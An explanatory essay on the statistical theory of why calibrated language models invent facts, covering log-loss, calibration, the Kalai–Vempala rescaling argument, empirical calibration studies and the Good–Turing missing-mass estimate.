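# Why calibrated language models invent facts: log-loss, rare facts and unanswerable questions

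## What a pre-trained model is trained to do, and what it means for it to be confident

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model produces. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are mostly right about well-known subjects, but on obscure ones they sometimes give a wrong date, title or name in the same even tone. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. On 11 May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source Chinese model, three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

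Other models also invent facts, and about things other than birthdays. The same researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007. All three titles and years were wrong; he finished it in 2001. In November 2025 they asked newer models what the letters PGGB stand for. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT answered with a term from statistics, Claude with an investment fund and DeepSeek with a group purchase. All three answers were wrong.

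According to the theory that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala began in 2024, a model can invent birthdays because its training went well, at least by the standard that the training applies. To see how that could be true, we need to be precise about what that standard is and what "confident" means for a machine that produces text.

### A probability distribution over texts

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The model assigns every possible text a number between zero and one, and the numbers add up to one. The number for "The cat sat on the mat" is tiny because there are so many possible texts, but it is far larger than the number for the same words in scrambled order.

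Popular accounts usually describe these systems as predictors of the next word. That is the same distribution written out step by step. The probability of a text is the probability of its first word, times the probability of the second word given the first, and so on to the end:

$$p(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n) = p(w_1)\, p(w_2 \mid w_1) \cdots p(w_n \mid w_1 \dots w_{n-1})$$

If a model gives "3" a probability of 1/30 after "Kalai was born on", and then gives "July" a probability of 1/12 after "3", it gives "3 July" a probability of 1/360.

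Because the two descriptions are equivalent, the same model can predict the next word in someone else's text or write text of its own. Predicting well does not make what it writes true. Kalai and Vempala illustrate this with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at a named restaurant. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", perhaps along with "salad", is predicting well. But if the same model writes such sentences unaided, choosing the name, day and restaurant itself, nearly all of them will be false.

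Some researchers have blamed invented facts on generating text one word at a time. A model may produce an opening such as "Adam Kalai was born on" and then have no true way to finish the sentence. Kalai and colleagues think this explains little, because people also utter one word at a time, and any distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a next-word distribution without changing any probabilities. This argument is statistically sound, but it leaves open whether a real network's limited computation at each word adds further errors. Kalai and Vempala grant that it may.

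A program generates text from a distribution by picking one word at a time. It can always pick the most likely word, in which case the same prompt always yields the same text. Or it can sample, drawing each word at random in proportion to its probability. Most chatbots sample, with a setting called temperature that favours the more likely words. DeepSeek's model card for the March 2025 version of V3 gives a temperature of 0.3 for the company's website and app. At 0.3, a word to which the model gives twice the probability of another is about ten times as likely to be picked.

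So the three dates are some evidence of how the model spread its probability. If one date had held 90% of the probability even after this tilt, three attempts would have produced three different dates less than 3% of the time, so probably no date dominated. But the random draw did not cause the error. If the app had always taken the most likely word, all three attempts would have given the same date, and that date would almost certainly have been wrong too, because nothing in the model favoured the true one.

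### What pre-training rewards

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve those predictions. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It may well follow a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training data. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards, such as fine-tuning on example dialogues and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to make highly scored responses more frequent. The DeepSeek app, for example, runs a post-trained model.

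A model is pre-trained to minimize log-loss, also called cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually occurred. The loss is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Log-loss severely penalises unfounded certainty. Suppose a text gives the birthday of somebody who does not appear in the model's training data. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its penalty for the date is about 5.9 (using natural logarithms), whichever date is correct. If it gives one date 99% and divides the rest evenly among the others, its penalty is almost zero when that date is correct, which happens one time in 365, and 10.5 otherwise. The average is also 10.5 to one decimal place. The model gets the lowest average penalty on unknown birthdays by spreading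 its probability across all the dates.

This calculation does not take truth into account. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's plain-language companion to the 2025 paper, points out that the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model receives only examples of what people wrote. Assigning probability to a false sentence increases the loss only because it leaves less probability for the sentences that did occur.

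### Calibration

This sort of honesty about odds is called calibration, and the standard example comes from weather forecasting. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considers a forecaster who states a probability of rain each day. He is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when he says 30%, and the same holds for every other probability he uses. If his observed frequencies are plotted against his stated probabilities, the points lie on the diagonal.

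Calibration measures whether events happen as often as a forecaster's probabilities imply, not how much the forecaster knows. Dawid observes that a forecaster who ignored the sky and quoted the long-run frequency of rain every day would be calibrated. So would a perfect forecaster who said 0% or 100% and was never wrong. Similarly, a model that gives each of 365 dates an equal chance of being a stranger's birthday is perfectly calibrated even though it has no idea when the birthday is, because one in 365 of its candidate dates is correct, as its probabilities imply.

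A base model predicts text, so pre-training compares its probabilities with how often things are written, whereas a reader cares how often they are true. Kalai and Vempala remove this gap by assuming that the training data contains no factual errors. They choose this as the most favourable case because, if a model hallucinates even when trained only on true statements, errors in the training data cannot be the whole explanation.

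Post-training often disturbs calibration. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities were close to the observed frequencies, but the model's probabilities after reinforcement learning were much further off (Kalai and Vempala reproduce these results). *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares the base versions of six models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. On average, the fine-tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% and calibration error by 13.1%. The theory concerns base models, whereas the replies in the birthday case came from a finished chatbot, so the case illustrates the phenomenon but is poor evidence for any particular explanation of it.

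### Two senses of "confident"

It seems paradoxical that a model trained to spread its probability across 365 dates answers "15 June" without expressing any doubt.

"Confident" can describe how a sentence is worded or how much probability the model gives it relative to the alternatives. "He was born on 15 June" is worded confidently, and "I think it may have been some time in June" is not. When people are being honest, they tend to match their wording to how sure they are, so listeners use the wording to judge how sure a speaker is. Nothing in pre-training ties a model's wording to its probabilities in this way.

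Writers of biographies, obituaries and encyclopaedias follow words like "Adam Kalai was born on" with a date, and they state it without hedging because they have looked it up. A good predictor of text will therefore assign nearly all its probability to an unhedged date coming next, even if it has no information about which date is correct and gives each one a probability of about 1/365. Sampling then produces one particular date, stated as assertively as the dates in the training data, and the reader cannot see how low its probability was.

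A calibrated language model that sounds sure is stating an answer drawn at random from its probabilities, without giving the probability. Dawid's forecaster would be doing the same if he privately put the chance of rain tomorrow at 30%, drew a ball from an urn in which 30% of the balls were marked "rain", and announced "It will rain tomorrow" or "It will be dry" according to the ball. His probabilities would still be well calibrated, but his announcements would sound certain, and on days with a 30% forecast they would be wrong 42% of the time. If there were 365 equally likely outcomes instead of two, he would be right only about once in 365 times.

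The hidden probability can be recovered, though, by asking the same question many times. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) did this at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They then used a second model to group the replies by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer, and took the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence. If the model is calibrated in this sense, the most common answer should be right about 70% of the time on questions where it makes up 70% of the replies. Base models of between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters were well calibrated across four sets of questions when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration was not reliable for post-trained models, or for base models that wrote out their reasoning before answering.

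That result shows that confidence in the second sense can be measured. In base models, the probability tracks how often the answer is right, even though no single reply shows it. By this method the three birthdays would count as low confidence, but only roughly, because three samples are very few and they came from a post-trained model at a temperature setting that skews the probabilities. Asking the chatbot how sure it is would be a different procedure, because the model generates "I am 90% sure" as text, just as it generates the date. Whether that stated figure matches the underlying probability is a separate empirical question.

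A person told to answer only if they knew would have checked how certain they were. A sampling program makes no such check unless training has built one into the probabilities. It is likely to output "I don't know" only if that response has more probability than all the dates combined.

### Arbitrary facts and facts that follow from a rule

Birthdays suit this argument because they follow no rule, so knowing a million other people's birthdays doesn't help a model predict Kalai's. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary and contrast them with systematic ones like 572 < 120523. Hardly anyone has ever written down that inequality, but a model that has learned how numbers work can get it right without having seen it. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong.

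OpenAI makes the same point with photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it is given enough pictures labelled "cat" or "dog". But if the pictures are labelled with each animal's birthday instead, even an advanced program can't learn to predict a new animal's birthday, because the picture doesn't contain that information. Spelling and matched brackets follow patterns that can be learned from examples, as the difference between cats and dogs can, so large models rarely get them wrong.

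Models do make mistakes on rule-governed questions, but better reasoning can fix those mistakes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in writing before it answers, spells out the word and reliably finds the single D. Reasoning helps here because the answer can be worked out from the question, but no method of reasoning can recover a birthday that appears neither in the question nor in the training data.

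Much ordinary knowledge combines arbitrary facts with facts that can be derived from them by rules. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, give the example that if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. A model that has learned how family relations combine can derive the third fact without having seen it in training, but it must have stored the first two, which are arbitrary.

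Models can easily learn an arbitrary fact that appears often in the training data. Einstein's birthday is as arbitrary as anyone's, but models seldom get it wrong. Arbitrary facts should cause trouble when they are also rare, which is why the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, is central to the theory. References to books and articles fit this explanation less well. They are arbitrary, but most appear in many places, so a model should have little trouble with them. Yet invented references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge this discrepancy and suggest that limited model capacity may be responsible.

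We can compare three accounts of why language models invent facts. Kalai and Vempala attribute it to calibration combined with training data that omit many arbitrary facts. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that a model that produces statements absent from its training data will, with high probability, produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, attribute it to limited memory, which can lead a model to accept falsehoods even when it has seen every true fact.

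## Why minimising log-loss makes a model calibrated

Of the three accounts, only Kalai and Vempala's requires base models to be calibrated. Developers train for low log-loss rather than directly for calibration, so the account depends on an argument that low log-loss leads to calibration. That argument holds only under certain conditions, which real models seem to meet for short answers but not for long texts.

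### The lowest possible loss

Write p(x) for the probability that the source of the training data produces the text x, and q(x) for the probability the model gives it. The log-loss is

$$L(q)=-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x)$$

No model can do better on this measure than one whose probabilities equal the source's. To see why, subtract the loss of that perfect model, summing over the texts the source can produce:

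$$L(q)-L(p)=-\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\;\ge\;-\sum_x p(x)\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}-1\right)=1-\sum_x q(x)\;\ge\;0$$

The first inequality holds because ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. So any departure from the source's probabilities increases the loss, by an amount called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The rest of the loss, L(p), is the entropy of the source, which comes from text being unpredictable.

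The next example is a birthday the model cannot know, in a text that always gives a date. The loss is in nats because the logarithms are natural.

| How the model divides its probability | Loss if the favoured date is right | Loss otherwise | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 365 dates | – | 5.90 | 5.90 |
| 90% on one date, the rest spread over the other 364 | 0.11 | 8.20 | 8.18 |
| 90% on "I don't know", the rest spread over 365 dates | – | 8.20 | 8.20 |

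Assigning equal probability to every date again gives the lowest expected loss, ln 365. The model that favours one date has a loss of ln 3640 whenever it is wrong, and the model that favours "I don't know" always has a loss of ln 3650. Favouring "I don't know" therefore scores slightly worse than favouring an arbitrary date, because that date is occasionally right and "I don't know" never appears in the text.

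A model that matched the source's probabilities exactly would, however, never state a false birthday. True text always gives the same date for a particular person's birthday, so the model would put all its probability on the correct date for everyone the source mentions. Kalai and colleagues note that such a model would need a prohibitive amount of training data. Giving every date equal probability is best only for a model that has not seen the birthday, when its loss is averaged over the dates the birthday might be.

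So the position of the log-loss minimum cannot explain why models hallucinate, and if anything it suggests that they shouldn't. The explanation has to come from something that is also true of models whose loss is well above the minimum.

### The rescaling argument

Kalai and colleagues ask whether a simple adjustment to the model would lower its loss. They define A as the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. They set the threshold at one divided by the number of possible errors, which is 1/364 for a birthday, but the calculation works for any threshold.

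Multiply the probability of every text in A by a number s and leave the other texts alone. The probabilities no longer add up to one, so divide them all by their new total, Z(s):

$$q_s(x)=\begin{cases} s\,q(x)/Z(s) & \text{if } x \in A\\ q(x)/Z(s) & \text{if } x \notin A\end{cases}\qquad Z(s)=s\,q(A)+1-q(A)$$

Here q(A) is the total probability the model gives to the texts in A, and p(A) is the total the source gives them. The adjustment raises the log-probability of a text in A by ln s, and the source produces such texts with probability p(A). It also lowers the log-probability of every text by ln Z(s). The new loss is therefore

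$$L(q_s)=L(q)-p(A)\ln s+\ln Z(s)$$

Differentiate with respect to s:

$$\frac{dL(q_s)}{ds}=-\frac{p(A)}{s}+\frac{q(A)}{Z(s)}$$

At s = 1 the model is unchanged and Z(1) = 1, which leaves

$$\left.\frac{dL(q_s)}{ds}\right|_{s=1}=q(A)-p(A),\qquad \delta=|q(A)-p(A)|$$

The slope of the loss is the model's rate of generating texts from A minus the source's rate. Suppose the model generates texts from A 50% of the time and the source 40%. The slope is then 0.1, so a slightly smaller s lowers the loss. The loss is lowest at s = 2/3, which reduces the model's rate to 40%.

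Both bad birthday models fail this test by a wide margin. For the model that favours a single date, A contains only that date. The model gives it a probability of 90%, but it is right once in 365 times, so δ is about 0.90. Choosing the best s makes every date equally likely and removes all 2.28 nats of excess loss. For the model that favours "I don't know", A contains only that reply. The model gives it a probability of 90%, but the source never produces it, so δ is exactly 0.9.

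If δ is not zero, some small adjustment lowers the loss. A model that training has brought to a local minimum must therefore have δ = 0, provided its parameters are flexible enough to imitate the adjustment. A model can have δ = 0 without being anywhere near perfect. Kalai and colleagues point out that an auditor could check from outside whether δ = 0, by taking some training texts and some texts the model wrote and comparing the fraction of each to which the model gives a probability above the threshold.

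### What the argument leaves open

A zero gap at one threshold is a much weaker condition than full calibration. Kalai and colleagues compare it with conditions one could set for Dawid's weather forecaster. The weakest requires his average forecast to match the overall frequency of rain. A stricter one also requires the two to match on days when his forecast was above some threshold, and Dawid's own requires them to match for each probability he forecasts. A zero δ corresponds to the single-threshold condition. It is weaker than a zero score on the usual measure, expected calibration error, which averages over all confidence levels.

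A model can also have δ = 0 without having learned anything. If it gave every plausible string the same probability, no string would be above the threshold, so q(A) and p(A) would both be zero, and so would the gap between them.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) separates calibration from knowledge exactly for next-token prediction. It splits the log-loss into the unpredictability of the text, the information in the preceding words that the model fails to use, and the calibration error. In the paper's example, a model that ignores the preceding words and always predicts each token with its overall frequency in the language has no calibration error. A model that gives equal probability to every possible birthday likewise loses 5.90 nats each time through missing information and nothing through miscalibration, whether the person is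 a stranger or Einstein. Putting 90% on an arbitrary date adds 2.28 nats of calibration error. The rescaling argument applies only to the calibration error.

The loss in the argument is also the expected loss on fresh text from the source, while training lowers the loss on a fixed sample. A model that keeps training on the same sample can continue to improve on it while becoming overconfident on fresh text. Nakkiran and colleagues think this is why image classifiers are often badly calibrated and base language models are not. Classifier developers care about the error rate and often keep training after the loss on held-out images starts to rise, whereas language model developers watch the held-out loss and stop when it rises. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, found that calibration error grew when they trained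 models repeatedly on the same scientific data.

Closing the gap can also reduce the loss by very little. In the example of 50% against 40%, the best rescaling saves 0.02 nats. In general the saving is at least 2δ², and close to that when A holds about half the probability. This is the saving on a whole document, whereas a model's log-loss on a page of prose is typically hundreds of nats. It isn't obvious that training will close the gap completely for so small a reduction.

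### Calibration of statements, not words

A model can be calibrated about the next word, about whole documents or about the facts it states. Kalai and Vempala argue that calibration on single words is too weak to matter here. Their example is the trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. Trigram models are naturally calibrated word by word, but they mostly produced gibberish, so they were never known for hallucinating.

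A model can be calibrated on words and still make errors, as a pair of sentences from Kalai and colleagues shows. One begins "She lost it and was completely out of" and should end "her mind". The other begins with "He" instead and should end "his mind". A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, which are "out of" in both cases. If the two sentences are equally common, its best prediction is 50% for "her" and 50% for "his", and each word does follow half the time. Its next-word probabilities are perfectly calibrated by Dawid's standard, yet half the sentences it completes are wrong.

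There is a second problem with words, which is that one fact has a great many wordings. The model's probability for a fact is spread over all of them, and no single word's probability reveals the total. So Kalai and Vempala define calibration over statements. Let p(y) now be the probability that a document from the source makes the statement y, and q(y) the probability that a document from the model does, in whatever words. Sort the statements into groups, so that the model gives every statement in a group the same probability. The model is calibrated if that probability equals the average of the source's probabilities over the group:

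$$q(y)=\frac{p(B)}{|B|}\quad\text{for every statement } y \text{ in every group } B$$

This is generative calibration, which compares the probability a model gives a statement with how often the source makes that statement. Dawid compared a forecast of rain with how often it rains. A world with only five statements is enough to show how generative calibration works.

| Statement | Source | Calibrated model | Miscalibrated model |
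|---|---|---|---|
| a | 40% | 35% | 50% |
| b | 30% | 35% | 20% |
| c | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| d | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| e (false) | 0% | 10% | 10% |

The calibrated model divides the statements into two groups and gives each statement its group's average probability in the source, which is 35% for a and b and 10% for c, d and e. It therefore produces e, the false statement, one time in ten. Nothing in its training distinguished e from c and d, and 10% is the correct average for the three. Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on hallucination starts from this situation.

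They measure miscalibration as the distance between the model and the group averages:

$$\text{Mis}(q,p)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{B}\sum_{y\in B}\left|\frac{p(B)}{|B|}-q(y)\right|$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. For the miscalibrated model it is 0.1, because 10% of the probability would have to move from a to b. Kalai and Vempala also allow coarser groups, which combine statements with similar probabilities so that each group holds a roughly equal share of what the model generates. Uzunoglu and colleagues explain that the choice of groups determines how strict the definition is. With everything in one group, only a model that treats all statements alike can pass. As the groups get finer, a model has to come closer to the source itself to pass. The theorem uses groups based on the model's own probabilities, so the model doesn't have to make any distinctions it doesn't already make.

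If the groups contain responses of exactly equal probability, the gap δ cannot exceed this miscalibration, because a threshold never splits a group. A model with zero miscalibration therefore has δ = 0 at every threshold, but a model with δ = 0 at one threshold may still be badly miscalibrated. The 2025 lower bound from Kalai and colleagues subtracts only δ, so it relies on a weaker form of calibration than the 2024 bound. The rescaling argument extends to the stronger form if the model can adjust each group separately, though training then has far more adjustments to find. The slope for a group B is q(B) − p(B), and if all these slopes are zero, the model is calibrated.

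Kalai and Vempala concede that generative calibration may be impossible to measure in practice, because a fact can be worded in exponentially many ways. They suggest testing it in artificial settings where each fact has one form. Experiments on real models measure a related property, so what they show about generative calibration depends on how closely the two match.

### Tests on words and multiple-choice questions

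The evidence supports the premise well for single tokens. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated the next-token predictions of 45 open-weight checkpoints from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi families, and log-loss on held-out text never fell by as much as 0.34%. But even a small gain in log-loss can correspond to a much larger calibration error. If a model's loss were 2 nats per token, a 0.34% gain would be about 0.007 nats, which is consistent with a calibration gap of nearly six percentage points at one threshold.

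The most familiar evidence is older and comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The base model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test, but reinforcement learning damaged its calibration. Both of the theory's main papers reprint the charts from this test.

Kalai and Vempala say in their caption, however, that this is not generative calibration, which is the kind the theorem concerns. The model is given four options, one of them right, and only has to divide its probability among the single tokens A, B, C and D, so it doesn't matter that an answer can be worded in many ways. A model asked to choose a stranger's birthday from four dates could give each 25% and be perfectly calibrated on such questions, yet put 90% on the same date whenever it writes its own sentences about strangers' birthdays.

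*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) repeated the GPT-4 test on open-weight models from OpenAI, Mistral, Meta, Qwen and Google, including base models where available. It used four sets of multiple-choice questions, from factual recall to graduate-level science. Fine-tuning to follow instructions made calibration worse in most model families, though notably not in Mistral's. Many of the tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter whatever the question. Calibration errors were also larger on questions that needed several steps of reasoning than on recall questions, which gives mild support to a theory about recall.

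That study also gives a reason to distrust summary figures. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 80% and is right 80% of the time has an expected calibration error close to zero, even though its confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Other researchers now rely on base models being calibrated. *BaseCal* (2026) and *SupportCal* (2026) both use a base model to correct the confidence of the post-trained model made from it. *BaseCal* worked at each stage of post-training for Olmo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model. *SupportCal* describes base models as generally better calibrated than their post-trained versions.

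### Tests on short answers

The study by Nakkiran and colleagues comes closest to the theory. They measure a model's confidence as the share of its answers that give its most common answer, in any wording. They also prove a theorem that extends the rescaling argument from texts to meanings. The theorem covers adjustments that scale the probability of every wording of the most common answer up or down, by any amount chosen for each level of confidence. For example, an adjustment might scale these probabilities down whenever the confidence is 70%. The theorem states that the confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such adjustment lowers the log-loss.

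This is an equivalence, so the remaining question is whether training finds the adjustments. A language model produces one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as an answer, whatever the wording, the model has to change its probabilities from the first token on, which requires some internal estimate of the answer it is likely to give. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if such estimates are available at each step, a small extra circuit is enough to carry out the adjustment. They then assume, without proof, that training leaves no easy improvement unused and so would find this circuit. They describe this step as a conjecture with partial support.

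The conjecture predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer immediately, because the distribution of answers is already implicit in the question. They may lose calibration when they reason in writing first, because the answer then depends on reasoning that hasn't happened yet. The conjecture gives no reason to expect calibration from models trained to maximise a reward.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations to test this. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and sampled 50 answers to each question. The base models' short answers were well calibrated, as predicted, and the smallest models, with under a billion parameters, were about as well calibrated as the largest. This fits the theory, which does not depend on model size, but differs from the results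 of multiple-choice studies, where larger base models tend to be better calibrated.

When base models reasoned first, they were underconfident on mathematics. Of the 50 answers to a GSM8K problem, the most common was almost always right, but it made up much less than all of them. Post-trained models were typically overconfident. A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B isolates the cause fairly well. The base version and a version fine-tuned only by log-loss on example dialogues were better calibrated. A third version, further trained on preferences between answers, was significantly worse. The change of objective, not fine-tuning as such, broke calibration in this case.

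The most direct test of the mechanism came from Nakkiran and colleagues, who trained a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of answers the model would give. They repeated this for three styles of answer. The models were well calibrated where the add-on learned the distribution easily and poorly calibrated where it did not, which was mostly when the model reasoned in writing. These are only fifteen data points from one set of problems, but the mechanism predicted this pattern, which could easily have failed to appear.

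In a second experiment, Müller and colleagues found that agreement among ten sampled answers tracked correctness well, even for post-trained models that reasoned at length. The methods differ, though. Müller and colleagues asked separately whether each multiple-choice option was correct, and their headline measure was the correlation between agreement and accuracy, which can be high even when a model is consistently overconfident. The experiment left out base models, so it doesn't count against the premise about them, but it does suggest that Nakkiran and colleagues' account of when calibration fails is incomplete.

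The test by Nakkiran and colleagues leaves two gaps for the theory of hallucination. First, they test only the top answer, and they explain that calibrating the whole distribution over answers would take a family of adjustments too large to learn. A lower bound on hallucination depends on that whole distribution, including the many unlikely statements that a model occasionally makes. Second, their questions come with correct answers, so the test compares confidence with truth rather than with the frequency of statements in the training source. Kalai and Vempala's assumption of error-free training data brings truth and frequency closer together, but real training data has errors. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to break down on questions that invite common misconceptions, where what people write differs from what is true.

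### Long texts

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study what happens when a model generates long texts. They compare the model's log-loss on human text with its entropy, H(q), which is the average negative log-probability it assigns to text it generates. If the two are equal, the model's own text is, on average, as unpredictable to it as human text.

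Entropy calibration is connected to log-loss by another version of the rescaling argument. Instead of multiplying some probabilities by s, raise the probability of every whole text to a power β and renormalise. The slope of the loss is then

$$\left.\frac{dL(q_\beta)}{d\beta}\right|_{\beta=1}=L(q)-H(q)$$

so any difference between entropy and log-loss means that training has left an improvement unused. The difference is also closely related to δ. Compute p(A) − q(A) at every threshold, keeping the sign, and add up the results on a logarithmic scale, and the total is exactly H(q) − L(q). If the entropy is too high, the model must be generating texts above some thresholds less often than people write them.

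Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families, Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia, with between 410 million and 72 billion parameters. They gave the models the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems, with 5,000 examples of each, and had the models continue for up to 1,024 tokens. On human text, the models' log-loss per token stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on. In the models' own text, the entropy per token started near the log-loss and then rose.

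Larger models were hardly better calibrated on prose. Calibration error fell with size roughly as a power law, with an exponent of about −0.05 for articles and stories and about −0.3 for code. Even at an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times the scale. Cao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which a generated text goes off course once it includes a token that occurred only once in training. More data reduces the chance of this very slowly in prose, where word frequencies have a long tail, and faster in code, where the tail is shorter. They say three datasets are too few to establish the relationship firmly.

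These results are compatible with single tokens being well calibrated. In pre-training, a model predicts the next token of text that a person wrote. When it generates, it continues its own text, including any small errors, and training on human text does not directly penalise what happens then. Sharpening the probabilities of whole texts would lower the log-loss, but this is infeasible because a sampler would have to normalise over every possible text. Lowering the temperature sharpens each token's probabilities separately, and Cao and colleagues found that this reduced the entropy but raised the log-loss. Fine-tuning to follow instructions did the same, and left the largest models with too little entropy. Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure could close the gap without raising the log-loss, given a reliable way to predict how unpredictable the rest of a text will be, but they describe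 it as impractical.

The rescaling argument assumes that the model can imitate the adjustment, which evidently fails for long texts. The assumption is safest for birthdays, the case the theory was built on, because they are only a few tokens long, and it is much less safe for a whole biography. Its failure on long texts gives little reason to expect fewer false statements. A model whose entropy is too high produces unlikely text more often than people do, and earlier work that Cao and colleagues cite found that errors increase with entropy.

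## The case that calibration forces hallucination on facts the data do not contain

Base models are most likely to be calibrated on short statements such as birthdays. Kalai and Vempala prove that a model calibrated on such statements must invent some of them, at a rate that depends on how much is missing from the training data. The theorem holds for any learning algorithm, regardless of computing power, but it assumes several conditions on the world and the training data.

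### Ten thousand statements

Suppose there are 10,000 plausible statements about who had what for lunch, and 200 of them are true. The training data contain 100 of the true ones. People mention these more often than the other 100, so they make up 80% of the statements the data source produces, and the 100 missing ones make up 20%. Nothing in the data distinguishes the missing true statements from the 9,800 false ones.

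A calibrated model that has learned the facts in its training data gives them 80% of its probability, because the source produces them 80% of the time. The remaining 20% must go to the 9,900 statements that are not in the data. Nothing in the data distinguishes the true ones from the false ones, so the model spreads the 20% evenly over them. All but 100 are false, so the model generates a falsehood 19.8% of the time.

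The table compares this model with three others. The log-losses are in nats per statement and are calculated assuming that the source states each seen fact equally often.

| Model | Probability on unseen statements | Miscalibration | Average log-loss | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, knows the seen facts | 20% | 0 | 6.02 | 19.8% |
| Only repeats seen facts | 0% | 0.2 | infinite | 0% |
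| Rarely goes beyond seen facts | 1% | 0.19 | 6.45 | 0.99% |
| Gives every statement the same probability | 99% | 0 | 9.21 | 98% |

The model that only repeats seen facts never produces a falsehood. But 20% of the time the source produces an unseen fact, to which this model assigns zero probability, so its log-loss is infinite. Its miscalibration is 0.2 because it gives seen facts the 20% of probability that belongs to unseen ones.

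The model that treats all statements alike is also perfectly calibrated, but it hallucinates 98% of the time. Calibration therefore sets a minimum hallucination rate but no maximum.

The model that rarely goes beyond the seen facts hallucinates a twentieth as often as the first one, and its loss is only 0.43 nats higher. Kalai and Vempala give a more extreme example. If you change any language model to output the word "yay" 99% of the time, it hallucinates less than 1% of the time, and its log-loss rises by at most 4.6 nats per document. That increase is small, since the log-loss on a page of prose is usually hundreds of nats. A model can therefore have a fairly low log-loss and hardly ever hallucinate, which is why the theorem assumes calibration instead of low loss.

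Pre-training is unlikely to stop at either of these models, though, because the rescaling argument applies to both. The "yay" model produces that word at least 99% of the time and the source practically never does, so the loss has a slope of about 0.99 in the direction of producing it less often. For the model that rarely goes beyond seen facts, the slope is 0.19.

### Estimating what the data left out

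The 20% in this example is the missing mass, the probability that the next fact drawn from the source is not in the training data. Nobody can measure it directly, because it depends on uncollected facts. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it from the sample alone when he and his assistant I. J. Good were breaking German ciphers in the Second World War.

The linguist Geoffrey Sampson gives the example of an observer who sees 1,000 birds, of which 58 are blackbirds and none are nightingales. The raw frequencies imply that nightingales do not exist. People often try to fix this by adding one to the count for every species. With 30 species on the list, that gives nightingales a probability of 1/1030, but this number comes from the length of the list and not from anything the observer saw.

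Turing's answer was to look at the species that turned up exactly once. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, published the method and credited Turing with its central formula. If a sample of N animals contains n₁ species that appear exactly once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is approximately

$$\frac{n_1}{N}$$

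The singleton rate is the share of sentences in the training data that give a fact found in no other sentence. Suppose ten sentences give somebody's birthday. Five give Einstein's, two give Marie Curie's, and the other three each give a different stranger's. Three of the ten sentences give a birthday that appears only once, so an estimated 30% of further birthday sentences will give a birthday that is not in the data.

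This works because the estimate is equivalent to removing each of the ten sentences in turn and checking whether the other nine contain its fact. They lack the fact only when the removed sentence is about one of the strangers rather than Einstein or Curie, so three of the ten checks find a "new" fact. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) describes the estimate as the average of many crude tests that each leave one observation out. The average estimates the missing mass for nine sentences, which is slightly larger than for ten. With n sentences, the expected difference is never more than 1/n.

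Ten sentences are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the error shrinks quickly. Kalai and Vempala show that, whatever the distribution of the facts, the singleton rate is within

$$3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\varepsilon)}{n}}$$

of the missing mass with probability at least 1 − ε. For a million statements and 99% confidence, that is 0.7 percentage points.

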